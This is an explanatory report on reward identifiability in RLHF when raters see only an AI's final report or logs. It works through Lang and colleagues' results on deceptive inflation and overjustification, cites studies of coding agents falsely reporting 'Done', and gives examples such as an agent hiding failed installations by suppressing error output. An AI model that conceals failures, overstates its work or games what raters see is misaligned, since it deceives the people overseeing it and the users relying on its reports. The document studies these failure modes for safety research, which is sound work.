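# Recovering the intended reward when raters see only part of what an AI did

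## What does it mean to recover a reward from ratings?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system towards a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. People called raters compare pairs of things the system has done and pick the one they prefer. A learning algorithm fits a numerical score, the reward, to those choices, and further training pushes the system towards behaviour that scores highly. Raters can only judge what they see. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that earlier theory assumed raters see everything, and that this is false for assistants that browse the web or run software tools in the background.

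A coding agent asked to fix a bug opens files, edits some of them, perhaps runs the tests, and ends with the message "task complete". The rater reads only this message, which the agent could send whether or not it had fixed the bug. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done", but the pull request the user had in mind tracked a different branch and never received the work. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can build other agents, the recorded actions contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. These numbers are small, but they suggest that inaccurate reports tend to overstate the work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026)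 points out that a convincing final message cannot by itself establish that the work took place.

Suppose raters could compare every possible report with every other, as many times as needed. Their choices might still not reveal what they want, because they see only the reports and not the work. But raters make assumptions about what work usually lies behind a given report, and a learner who knew those assumptions might be able to infer the raters' values from their choices. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes succeeds completely and sometimes cannot succeed at all. To define success, we can start with the easy case of a rater who sees everything.

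### States, returns and policies

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process. At each moment the world is in some state: for the coding agent, the contents of the files, which tests have run, what the terminal shows. The agent takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A trajectory is the full sequence of states in one task, s = s₀, s₁, …, s_T, whether or not anyone watches. A reward function R gives each state a number, and the return adds these up along the trajectory:

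G(s) = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … + γᵀR(s_T)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is the agent's rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state. A policy's value J is the average return over the trajectories it produces, weighted by how often each occurs. The best policy is the one with the highest J.

R and G stand for what the rater wants, so nobody can look them up. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give several reasons why the rater may be unable to report G directly. The rater may not have access to the whole trajectory. Even with access, they may lack the skill to judge it, as with an attempted mathematical proof whose correctness they cannot check. And people who know what they like may still be unable to express it as a number. Asking for comparisons instead of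 numbers solves only the last of these problems.

Lang and Forré also drop the requirement that the return be a sum of rewards for single states. This allows for raters who care about a property of the whole trajectory that need not belong to any single state, such as whether the report matches the changes to the code. The argument below about returns holds without this requirement, which is needed only for the step from returns back to rewards.

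Lang and colleagues study a setting in which the acting system sees the full state but the rater does not. This differs from the much older problem of an agent that must act on incomplete information, whose work a rater with a full view could still judge correctly. The learning algorithm may lack information too, for instance about which of several raters made a given choice, a case that Siththaranjan and colleagues analysed in 2023. Lang and colleagues set that complication aside by assuming a single rater with fixed values.

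### From values to choices

To infer values from choices one needs an assumed rule that links them, a choice model. The standard one goes by the names Boltzmann and Bradley–Terry. A rater who compares trajectories s and s′ prefers s with probability

P(s preferred to s′) = σ(β(G(s) − G(s′))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The sigmoid function σ turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. When the returns are equal, the rater is equally likely to choose either option, and as the gap grows, the rater more reliably chooses the one with the higher return. The positive number β measures how sharply the rater responds to a gap.

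Imagine three trajectories of the coding agent, all ending in the same message:

| Trajectory | What happened | Return |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent fixed the bug and ran the tests | 5 |
| B | The agent fixed the bug but ran no tests | 3 |
| C | The agent changed nothing | 2 |

With β = 1, a rater who watches the full trajectories prefers A to B with probability σ(2), about 88 per cent. The same rater prefers A to C about 95 per cent of the time and B to C about 73 per cent. A much less attentive rater, with β = 0.1, prefers A to B only 55 per cent of the time.

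Real raters depart from this rule. For example, *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) argues that a nearly even split may mean that two options are close in value or that the difference between them is hard to notice. The rule is best read as a generous assumption, because if recovery fails for raters this orderly, there is little reason to expect it to work for less orderly ones.

### What unlimited comparisons determine

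A quantity is identifiable if unlimited feedback would determine it, up to differences that do not affect which behaviour is best. With unlimited feedback, raters compare each pair again and again, so the learner knows every choice probability exactly. If two return functions produce the same probabilities but differ on which behaviour is best, the learner cannot tell them apart by collecting more ratings.

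Whether ratings determine the reward is a separate question from how many ratings a learner needs in practice. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) traces that number to how decisive the preferences are and how well the compared pairs link up. In Xing's analysis, telling a gap of +δ from one of −δ takes on the order of 1/(β²δ²) comparisons, so halving the gap quadruples the number needed. Whether a neural network fits the ratings well is also a separate question, because a network can reproduce every rating and still learn the wrong values if they predict the same ratings as the correct ones.

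For a rater who sees everything, the answer is reassuring. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved it as part of a catalogue of what different kinds of feedback leave open, and the core of the proof is short. The sigmoid never takes the same value twice, so one can run it backwards. If p is the probability of preferring s to s′, then

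G(s) − G(s′) = (1/β) · ln(p/(1 − p))

For A against C, p is about 0.953, and ln(0.953/0.047) is about 3, which is the true gap between their returns. The same calculation gives the gap for every other pair. If we use C as the reference and set its return to 0, the gaps put A at 3 and B at 1. The true returns of A, B and C were 5, 3 and 2, so each recovered value is 2 too low. We can't detect this error from comparisons, because adding a constant to every return leaves the differences unchanged.

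The error also doesn't matter for choosing a policy. Suppose an ambitious policy produces A 60 per cent of the time and C the other 40 per cent, while a cautious one always produces B. The ambitious policy is worth 1.8 and the cautious one 1 on the recovered returns, compared with 3.8 and 3 on the true returns. Since a policy's probabilities add up to one, adding a constant to every return changes every policy's value by that constant and leaves their ranking unchanged. Comparisons therefore determine the return up to a constant, which is enough to identify the best policy.

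The argument as stated assumes that the learner knows β. A learner that doesn't know β recovers only β times the return, but multiplying every return by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best either. Raters also don't need to compare every pair directly. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the classical result requires only that the comparisons connect the items. For example, comparing A with B and B with C also fixes the gap between A and C. If no chain of comparisons connects two items, the gap between them can't be recovered. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if raters only compare answers to the same prompt, one can add a different constant for each prompt without changing any choice probability. This is also harmless for a system that answers prompts but doesn't select them.

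The proof relies on the rater making mistakes. If a rater always picked the trajectory with the higher return, their choices would give only the order A, B, C. Returns of 3, 1 and 0 fit that order, and so do 3, 2.9 and 0. Under the first set the ambitious policy wins, 1.8 to 1, but under the second the cautious policy wins, 2.9 to 1.8. Skalse and colleagues accordingly rank error-free comparisons as less informative than noisy ones, and they stress that this depends heavily on the precise form of the noise. In this model, how often a rater errs is the only measure of how strongly they prefer one trajectory to another. Recovering the reward therefore relies heavily on an assumption about human error, even when nothing is hidden from the rater.

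### Why the reward can stay open without harm

The return is a sum, and different rewards can add up to the same total. The best-known way to shift reward around without changing what is best is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Here the reward R(s, a, s′) belongs to a step, from state s by action a to state s′. One chooses any function Φ on states, the potential, and replaces the reward with

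R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose Φ is 10 in the state "bug fixed, tests not yet run" and 0 everywhere else, with γ = 0.9. The step into that state adds 9 to the reward. The step out subtracts 10, but it comes one step later, so discounting reduces the penalty to 9. The two cancel, so an agent would gain nothing by repeatedly entering and leaving the state to collect the bonus.

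Over a whole trajectory all the intermediate terms cancel in the same way. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives what is left for a trajectory of T steps:

G′(s) = G(s) + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The agent does not choose its starting state, so the last term is the same for every policy. The middle term goes to zero over an endless trajectory if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In a task that ends, it may not, and an agent that stopped work at "bug fixed, tests not yet run" would keep its extra 9. This is why *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires the potential to be zero in terminal states. With that condition, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes Φ(s) as credit assigned to a state, which every trajectory starting there loses from its total. *A Unified Framework for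 Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the 1999 theorem and its qualified converse: apart from rescaling the reward or adding a constant, potential shaping is the only change of this step-by-step kind that is safe for every environment and original reward.

Skalse and colleagues show in their Lemma B.3 that almost nothing other than potential shaping leaves the comparisons unchanged. Suppose R and R′ produce returns that differ by the same constant k on every trajectory from a starting state. Take any state the agent can reach, and a path of n steps that leads there. The path contributes the same amount to the gap between the two returns whatever the agent does next. The gap on the rest of the trajectory must then be k minus the gap on the path, all divided by γⁿ. This number is the same for every continuation, and it depends only on the state. Call it Φ. Comparing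 Φ just before a step with Φ just after it gives the shaping formula above.

Together with the inverted sigmoid, this yields their Theorem 3.9. Comparisons of full trajectories determine the reward up to potential shaping, with a potential that is the same in all starting states, and up to arbitrary changes on steps the agent can never reach. If the reward may depend only on single states, fewer potentials are possible, but usually some remain. For example, with γ = 0.9, a constant potential of 10 lowers the reward of every state by 1 and the return of every endless trajectory by 10.

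Leaving the rewards of unreachable steps undetermined is harmless only while those steps stay unreachable. If someone trains a coding agent in a sandbox without network access and then deploys it with access, these comparisons give no information about the rewards for using the network. The rewards the learner assigns there depend on the algorithm's inductive biases. What remains undetermined also depends on the questions raters are asked as much as on the raters themselves. Skalse and colleagues show that if raters could compare a single step with doing nothing at all, their choices would fix the reward of every possible step, though a rater would probably struggle to answer such questions about one keystroke in a terminal.

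### Why an open return is different

Skalse and colleagues propose that ambiguity is tolerable if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Ambiguity due to potential shaping meets this criterion, but ambiguity that leaves the return function undetermined by more than a constant may well fail it.

In the earlier example, the recovered returns were 3 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. If the feedback had left the value of C open, a return function with C at 4 would fit the feedback as well as the true one. An agent trained on it would learn to leave the program untouched and write "task complete". The two return functions differ by more than an added constant or a reshuffling of reward between steps.

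If raters see everything the AI did, comparing A with C is enough to rule out the false values. Raters would prefer A to C 95 per cent of the time under the true values and 27 per cent under the false ones. A rater who reads only the final message cannot make that comparison, because A and C look identical. They judge the message by the return they expect, given their beliefs about what the AI did. If the returns of A and C change in ways that cancel out in this expectation, the rater's choices stay the same. Lang and colleagues describe this ambiguity as genuine missing information about what the human intends, since it can leave open which policy is best.

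## What does ordinary preference training learn when raters see only part of what happened?

A rater who reads "task complete" has to guess what the AI did. Lang and colleagues model this by adding to the Markov decision process a rule for what the rater sees and the probabilities the rater assigns to what they didn't see. One can then work out exactly what preference training learns if it wrongly assumes that the rater saw everything.

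### What the rater expects behind an observation

The observation function O maps each state to what the rater sees in that state, which may be nothing. A trajectory s therefore produces a sequence of observations, o = O(s). For the coding agent, this might be a log of every command, or a long blank followed by one message. The agent's own report counts as an observation if we treat the message as part of the final state. The function is deterministic if a given state always produces the same observation. Even then, it may not be reversible, because many different trajectories can produce the same log.

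After seeing observation o, the rater gives each trajectory s a probability B(s | o). Lang and colleagues require only that these probabilities add up to one for each observation. A careful rater might compute them with Bayes' rule, from knowledge of the environment and a guess about what kind of agent is acting, but their main results don't require this and also apply to a rater with groundless suspicions. The belief matrix B contains all these probabilities, with one row per observation and one column per trajectory.

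The rater values an observation at the return they expect behind it:

(B·G)(o) = Σ B(s | o) · G(s), summed over all trajectories s

The observed return of a trajectory is the value the rater gives to the observation it produces:

G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s))

The coding agent's three trajectories have returns of 5 (bug fixed, tests run), 3 (bug fixed, no tests) and 2 (nothing changed). Suppose a rater who reads the message all three produce thinks they are 60, 10 and 30 per cent likely, respectively. The rater expects a return of 0.6 · 5 + 0.1 · 3 + 0.3 · 2 = 3.9, so all three trajectories have an observed return of 3.9.

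### Why training learns the observed return

The choice model is the same as before, except that the rater now compares expected returns:

P(o preferred to o′) = σ(β((B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′)))

Ordinary training ignores the difference between o and s. It looks for a return function G̃ that would explain the same choices if the rater had seen the trajectories themselves:

P(s preferred to s′) = σ(β(G̃(s) − G̃(s′)))

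With unlimited ratings, running the sigmoid backwards as before gives

G̃(s) − G̃(s′) = G_obs(s) − G_obs(s′)

If we hold s′ fixed as a reference, G̃ equals G_obs plus a constant. This is the core of Lang and colleagues' Proposition 4.1. With deterministic observations, the policy that is best under the values ordinary RLHF learns is the one with the highest average observed return, J_obs. The learned values fit the ratings perfectly, so a developer who checked only the fit would find nothing wrong.

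With unlimited ratings, a reward model that reads the full record of the work does no better than one that reads only what the rater read, because the only values that reproduce the rater's choices are the observed returns plus a constant. With limited ratings, a network might generalise in a helpful or a harmful way, and the proposition doesn't cover that case.

Rearranging the sum behind J_obs shows where it goes wrong. J weights each trajectory's return by how often the trajectory occurs, while J_obs weights it by the probability the rater ends up assigning to that trajectory, on average. The rater's values are the same in both sums, but training on J_obs rewards the AI for getting the rater to believe that something good happened.

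G_obs need not be a sum of rewards for single states, even when G is. A learner that builds its return function by adding up state rewards may therefore be unable to represent G_obs exactly. Lang and colleagues set this problem aside in their proof by assuming a learner without that restriction.

### Dropping the reward model does not help

Many developers train language models on preferences without fitting a separate reward model. The best-known method comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They start from the usual objective: maximise the reward, minus a penalty of strength λ for drifting away from a reference model, normally the model as it was before this stage of training. For a prompt x and answer y, the best policy under this objective is

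π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r = λ ln(π/π_ref) + λ ln Z(x). When a rater compares two answers to the same prompt, the Z(x) term cancels. So one can adjust the policy until these log-ratios predict the raters' choices, and in doing so one has fitted a reward without ever writing it down.

If y includes work the rater doesn't see, such as hidden tool calls, the implicit reward is again the observed return. Lang and colleagues argue this using a more general method from *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023). Hejna and Sadigh prove that the method converges to the optimal policy for whichever reward best matches the choices, subject to a regularising term, and that it reduces to direct preference optimization when each prompt calls for a single decision.

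The penalty does change the outcome somewhat. Suppose the rater from the example gives a value of 2 to the message "I could not fix the bug", and doesn't mind a false message in itself. An agent that changed nothing then gets a true return of 2 from either message, but an observed return of 3.9 from the false one and 2 from the honest one. With λ = 1, training therefore multiplies the odds of the false message over the honest one by e^1.9, or about 6.7. But the three trajectories that end in "task complete" have the same observed return, so they keep the proportions they had in the reference model. Training therefore makes the agent claim success more often, but gives it no incentive to stop doing the work behind the claim, at least if the learner reaches the exact optimum. An agent trained purely to maximise J_obs, without the penalty, could stop doing the work altogether without lowering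 its observed return.

### A policy that looks better and is worse

Lang and colleagues measure a rater's mistakes about a trajectory in two parts:

- overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))
- underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

The rater who expects 3.9 overestimates the unchanged program by 1.9 and the untested fix by 0.9, and underestimates the tested fix by 1.1. Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) are the average overestimate and underestimate over the trajectories that a policy π produces. If the agent produces the tested fix 60 per cent of the time, the untested fix 10 per cent and the unchanged program 30 per cent, both averages are 0.66 and the errors cancel. If the agent then shifts to always leaving the program unchanged, the observed return stays at 3.9 while the true return drops to 2.

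A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to another policy if its average overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher. Lang and colleagues base this on a philosophical account of deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. The definition doesn't require intent, so it applies even to an agent that has no notion of a rater. The agent also need not have caused the fact it conceals. In one of their examples, an agent that starts in a bad state gives up reward to make it look as if it may have started somewhere else.

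A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error and a lower true value J. The name comes from a psychological effect in which people start to depend on outside rewards to keep working. Correcting a rater's underestimate is usually good, and it counts as a failure only when it lowers the true return. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting going over last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

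Their Theorem 4.5 concerns a policy π_obs that is best by J_obs and a policy π* that is best by J, where neither is best by the other standard. Relative to π*, the policy π_obs must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof takes a few lines. On any trajectory at most one of the errors is above zero, so

E⁺(s) − E⁻(s) = G_obs(s) − G(s)

Averaging over the trajectories of a policy gives

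Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

Going from π* to π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so the right-hand side goes up. The left-hand side must go up too, which means Ē⁺ rises or Ē⁻ falls. If Ē⁺ rises, we have deceptive inflation, because J_obs has also risen. If Ē⁻ falls, we have overjustification, because J has also fallen.

This is just algebra and would hold for any belief matrix. The substantive claim is Proposition 4.1, that training pushes towards J_obs. The theorem then sorts the resulting damage into two kinds. Their definitions are not quite symmetrical, since deceptive inflation doesn't require the true return to fall. A policy could be better than its predecessor, look even better than it is, and still meet the definition.

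### Hiding a failed installation

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent is supposed to install Nvidia's drivers on a computer and then CUDA, the software that lets programs compute on the graphics card. CUDA installs with probability p if the drivers are there, and always fails without them. The agent can run the CUDA installation normally, so that the log records success or failure. It can also add "2>/dev/null" to the command, which discards error messages, so the log still shows a success but not a failure.

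Installing the drivers has a reward of 1, and installing CUDA has a reward of 10. A failed CUDA installation has a reward of −5, or −5 − r if the agent hides the failure, where r ≥ 0 is the extra penalty for hiding it. Starting and stopping have a reward of 0, and there is no discounting. The rater sees only the log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater assigns probability p_H to a hidden failure and 1 − p_H to the agent never having tried to install it. For simplicity, Lang and colleagues use the same p_H whether or not the log mentions drivers.

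| What happened | What the log shows | True return | Observed return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers and CUDA installed | Both successes | 11 | 11 |
| Drivers installed, CUDA failed, error logged | Drivers, CUDA error | −4 | −4 |
| Drivers installed, CUDA failed, error hidden | Drivers | −4 − r | 1 − p_H(5 + r) |
| Drivers installed, then stopped | Drivers | 1 | 1 − p_H(5 + r) |
| No drivers, CUDA failed, error logged | CUDA error | −5 | −5 |
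| No drivers, CUDA failed, error hidden | Nothing | −5 − r | −p_H(5 + r) |
| Stopped at once | Nothing | 0 | −p_H(5 + r) |

The entry for a log that mentions only drivers is the weighted average of the values of the two explanations the rater considers possible: p_H(−4 − r) + (1 − p_H) · 1 = 1 − p_H(5 + r). A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors. Both versions are worth 11, so the ambiguity does no harm here, though it will affect what a better-informed learner could recover.

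Attempting CUDA after the drivers is worthwhile if 10p − 5(1 − p) is positive, that is, if p is above 1/3. With p = 0.5, r = 1 and p_H = 0.5, the options after installing the drivers come out as follows:

| Policy | True value J | Observed value J_obs | Ē⁺ | Ē⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |

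Open logging is the best policy, but ordinary training selects hiding. Hiding has a higher J_obs and a higher overestimation error than open logging, so hiding is deceptive inflation.

The unresolved issue about state rewards does not affect this example, because the following rewards reproduce every observed return in the first table: −3 for the start, 1 for installing the drivers, 13 for CUDA, −2 for a logged failure and 0 for a hidden one. The rater thinks a hidden failure is worse than a logged one, with a penalty of 6 rather than 5, but the learned rewards make the logged failure worse.

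How suspicious would the rater have to be to prevent this? The two ways of installing CUDA differ only when the installation fails. Open logging then has an observed return of −4, and hiding has 1 − p_H(5 + r). Training therefore prefers hiding whenever

1 − p_H(5 + r) > −4, which is the same as p_H < 5/(5 + r)

The threshold doesn't depend on the chance of success p. With r = 1 it is 5/6, so a rater who is 80 per cent sure that a silent log hides a failure still trains the agent to conceal failures. The silent log only has to look better than an admitted failure, and a 20 per cent chance that the agent never tried is enough for that.

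A rater who minds concealment more can be less suspicious, because the threshold falls to 1/2 at r = 5 and to 1/5 at r = 20. But the true loss from hiding is (1 − p)r, which grows with r. With p = 0.5, training loses half a point at r = 1. At r = 20, a rater whose suspicion is 15 per cent still ends up with an agent that hides errors, and loses 10 points.

Lang and colleagues checked this by running the training. They used a synthetic rater's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of the eight trajectories to fit a reward for each state by logistic regression, then computed the best policy for those rewards. With the numbers in the second table, all ten runs produced the policy that hides errors. When they varied r and p_H, the policy switched to open logging exactly where the formula predicts. This confirms the algebra and shows that ordinary fitting finds the predicted policy in a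 problem with seven states. It is not evidence about human raters, since the rater was synthetic.

Suspicion can also lead training to the wrong policy when CUDA is unlikely to install. Take p = 0.1, r = 1 and p_H = 0.9. The best policy is to install the drivers and stop, for a true return of 1, but the suspicious rater sees the short log and estimates the return at −4.4. Attempting CUDA with open logging has a true and observed value of −2.5, so training selects it. The agent makes an attempt that will probably fail, in full view, because otherwise the rater would suspect it of having failed in secret. This is overjustification. The underestimation error falls from 5.4 to 0, but the true return falls by 3.5. A more trusting rater wouldn't fix this, since below the threshold of 5/6 training goes back to hiding errors. For any p between 0 and 1/3, no level of suspicion leads ordinary training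 to the right policy. Attempting CUDA with errors hidden always looks better to the rater than stopping, because it produces the same log if the installation fails and a visible success if it works.

Both failures can also occur together. In a companion example, the agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a numerical library, with default settings that log only errors. If the log doesn't mention NumPy, either it installed cleanly or the agent never tried. If the rater is 90 per cent confident of a clean installation and the real chance of success is 0.5, training teaches the agent to stop after Python and take credit for work it didn't attempt. Stopping appears to be worth 5.5 but is really worth 1, while attempting the installation is worth 3. Compared with attempting it, stopping raises the overestimation error from 0 to 4.5 and lowers the underestimation error from 0.25 to 0.

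Raters can't always avoid these problems by choosing their answers more cleverly, as a small counterexample from Lang and colleagues shows. An agent can choose between outcomes a, b and c. The rater wants c but can't tell it from b, and an attempt at c occasionally ends in a. If the rater's answers favour the observation shared by b and c, training picks b, which produces that observation every time. If they favour a, training picks a. No pattern of answers makes c the single best choice, so the problem isn't only due to raters' poor beliefs or noisy judgement. A learner that accounts for what the rater can see may do better, though any remaining ambiguity still limits it.

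### How far the theorem reaches

Proposition 4.1 requires deterministic observations. Suppose a trajectory is equally likely to produce a log the rater values at 6 or one they value at 0, and the rater compares it with something worth 0. The average gap is 3, but with β = 1 the rater prefers the trajectory about 99.8 per cent of the time after the good log and 50 per cent after the bad one, or roughly 75 per cent overall. A learner that inverts the sigmoid infers a gap of about 1.1. In such cases, ordinary training learns neither the true return nor G_obs, and the theorem doesn't describe the resulting policy.

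The theorem also compares optimal policies, which real training rarely reaches. But Lang and colleagues show in a lemma that the argument works for any two policies, provided that one has the higher J_obs and the other the higher J. It therefore covers training with a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The reference model incurs no penalty, so a trained model that differs from it can score higher on the penalized objective only if its observed return is higher. If the trained model's true return is lower, it must show deceptive inflation or overjustification relative to the reference model.

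However, whether a policy misleads raters is a separate question from whether it is suboptimal. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which training picks an option that is better than it looks but still not the best, because the best option looks the same to raters as a disastrous one. In another case, training picks the best option even though the rater overestimates it. A developer therefore couldn't tell whether training had picked the wrong policy just by measuring how much raters overestimate the trained model.

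Finally, the analysis assumes that the rater's belief stays fixed while the agent changes, which may be the assumption that matters most in practice. Once the CUDA agent always hides its errors, a log that mentions only the drivers always means a hidden failure, and the correct value of p_H is 1. A rater who noticed this would become more suspicious, and once p_H passed 5/6, training would lead back to open logging. But an agent that logs openly never produces a log that mentions only the drivers, so the rater would get no further evidence about what such a log means and could easily grow trusting again. If the rater knows the agent's policy and reasons perfectly, J_obs and J are equal, but raters who judge isolated pairs of reports without knowing which version of the model wrote them probably have little chance to keep up with changes in the policy.

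## Can ratings of a final report alone identify the reward?

When raters see only one report per task, their choices reveal the return they expect given each report, up to a shared constant. Lang and colleagues show that even a learner who knows the raters' beliefs can't rule out changes to the return function that leave these expected returns the same. Together these changes make up the ambiguity, which is usually large when reports are short and tasks are complicated.

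### Counting reports against outcomes

Suppose it takes d independent numbers to pick out one return function from all the possible ones, and the agent can send n distinct reports. Each report gives the learner one linear equation, which says that the average of the returns, weighted by the rater's belief, equals the value the rater gives to the report. Since n equations can settle at most n unknowns,

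dimension of the ambiguity ≥ d − n

This is the rank–nullity theorem from linear algebra, applied to the belief matrix B. It holds for any beliefs, whether the raters are well informed or badly mistaken.

The size of d depends on what raters care about. If the return adds up rewards for single states, d can't exceed the number of states, however many trajectories there are. The NumPy example from earlier has seven states, eight trajectories and seven distinguishable logs. Its returns have only six dimensions, because lowering the starting state's reward by 3 and raising every other state's by 1 leaves all the totals unchanged. Seven logs could therefore be enough, and Lang and colleagues show that they are. But if the rater valued each trajectory as a whole, d would be 8, and at least one dimension would be undetermined. The CUDA example has only five distinguishable logs for its eight trajectories,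 so at least one dimension is undetermined with state rewards, and at least three are if the rater values whole trajectories.

A final report often describes something that raters value as a whole. In the simplest case, a multi-armed bandit, the agent makes one choice, one outcome follows and the task ends. Each outcome is then its own state, and the rater can give it any value. This is Lang and colleagues' Corollary C.28, and it makes d equal to the number of outcomes, N. d also equals N in longer tasks if we follow Lang and Forré in not requiring the return to be a sum of rewards, and don't restrict it in any other way. If the rater considers only outcomes that could have produced the report, no outcome appears in more than one equation. The ambiguity then has exactly N − n dimensions, because a report that k outcomes could have produced leaves k − 1 free parameters.

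Suppose a rater cares about twenty yes-or-no facts about a task, such as whether the tests passed. If any combination of these facts can occur, there are 1,048,576 possible outcomes, so an agent with 100 possible reports leaves at least 1,048,476 dimensions of the return undetermined. But if the rater gives each fact a fixed value and adds these up, 21 numbers describe the return (one per fact and a constant), and 100 reports could be enough. Whether reports can identify the return therefore depends heavily on what one assumes about the structure of the raters' values.

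Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that can't see the true state and has to estimate it from noisy observations. Part of the error in their bound shrinks with more comparisons, and another part shrinks as the learner's model of the environment improves. More comparisons and a better model wouldn't remove the ambiguity described here, because it comes from what the raters can't see and remains even if the learner knows everything about the environment and has unlimited ratings.

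### What is a false report worth?

The following example uses numbers invented for this report, though Lang and colleagues analyse a problem with the same structure. An agent can succeed and report "done", fail and report "done", or fail and admit it. Let a be the value of a success reported as "done" and b the value of a failure reported as "done". Comparisons depend only on differences in value, so we can set the value of an admitted failure to 0.

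A rater who reads "done" believes it with probability 0.8. With β = 1, this rater prefers "done" to an admission of failure 99.75 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 6. The learner therefore knows that

0.8a + 0.2b = 6

Many pairs of values satisfy this equation, including these three:

| Success reported as done (a) | Failure reported as done (b) | False report against admitted failure (0) | Best behaviour under these values |
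|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | Below | Try to succeed, and admit any failure |
| 6 | 6 | Above | Report "done", whether or not the work succeeded |
| 5 | 10 | Far above | Fail on purpose and report "done" |

Raising a by 1 and lowering b by 4 never changes the ratings, so there are infinitely many other solutions. If the rater's true values are 10 and −10 but the learner infers 5 and 10, the agent learns to produce an outcome worth −10 every time. Lang and colleagues prove that this danger doesn't depend on these numbers. When two of three outcomes look alike, then for each of those two, some return function fits the ratings and ranks that outcome first, even if it is really the worst of the three.

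Ordinary preference training learns the middle row, since both outcomes behind "done" have an observed return of 6. So even a learner who knows the rater's beliefs exactly can't rule out what ordinary training learns. This is true whenever returns are unrestricted and the rater considers only outcomes that fit the report, because those outcomes all have the same observed return and their average is therefore that return.

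A learner that models raters' beliefs can do worse than one that doesn't. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, two outcomes look alike and are equally good, while a third is visibly better. Ordinary training correctly picks the third, but some return functions that fit the ratings under the correct belief model rank one of the first two highest. Knowing the beliefs removes a false assumption, but the learner still needs a way to choose among the return functions that fit the ratings.

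Assuming that the rater doesn't mind a false report in itself would settle the example. A failure would then be worth 0 whether or not the agent admits it, and a would have to be 7.5. But a developer would most want to learn how bad the rater thinks a false report is, and this assumption fixes the answer in advance. Ratings reveal especially little about this when raters trust the report. If the rater thought "done" was true with probability 0.99, b could fall by 99 for every point added to a without changing the ratings.

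### Raters who trust the report less

Now suppose there is another group of raters with the same values and the same noise, but who believe "done" with probability only 0.5. They show no preference between "done" and an admission of failure, which gives

0.5a + 0.5b = 0

So b = −a, and substituting this into the trusting group's equation gives 0.6a = 6. The only solution is a = 10 and b = −10. The sceptical group has the same effect as a new report, because it adds a row to the belief matrix that isn't a multiple of the existing one. The difference a − b is the gap between the groups' preferences divided by the gap between their beliefs, 6/0.3 = 20.

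This depends on the groups sharing the same values. Suppose the trusting raters value both outcomes at 6, while the sceptical ones value a success at 4 and a false report at −4. Their ratings would be the same as before, and the learner would still infer values of 10 and −10, which match neither group's. Without shared values, there are four unknowns and only two equations.

The learner also has to know the beliefs fairly accurately. Suppose the true values are 10 and −10, but the sceptics really believe "done" with probability 0.7. They will show a preference of 4. A learner who assumes 0.5 then infers values of about 7.3 and 0.7, and so ranks a false report slightly above an honest admission. The closer the two groups' beliefs are, the more the same error distorts the inferred values, because the learner divides by the difference between those beliefs.

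The assumption of equal noise makes no difference in the original example, because the sceptics are indifferent and would choose evenly at any β, but it matters if they have a preference. Sceptics with a belief of 0.6 would expect "done" to be better by 2. If they responded to this gap three times as sharply as the trusting group, a learner that assumed equal noise would infer a gap of 6 and conclude that a false report is worth as much as a real success.

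The learner also needs to know which group gave each rating. If we pool the two groups in equal numbers, "done" wins about 75 per cent of the time, which looks like a single preference of about 1.1. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that anonymous pairwise comparisons identify only the overall direction of preference, and that asking the same rater repeatedly and allowing abstentions reveals more about why raters disagree. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) similarly proves that, without information about who gave each rating, no estimator that minimises an average loss over the data can consistently estimate how much raters' values vary.

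A developer could try to create the two groups by assigning raters at random and telling each group a different figure for the share of reports that are false. Random assignment would make the groups' values similar on average, but raters might not believe the figure they were given.

### When the agent writes the report

Lang and colleagues assume that what the rater sees depends only on the state of the environment and not directly on the agent's actions. They leave out cases like one they mention, in which an AI system manages someone's assets and falsely assures the owner that they are growing.

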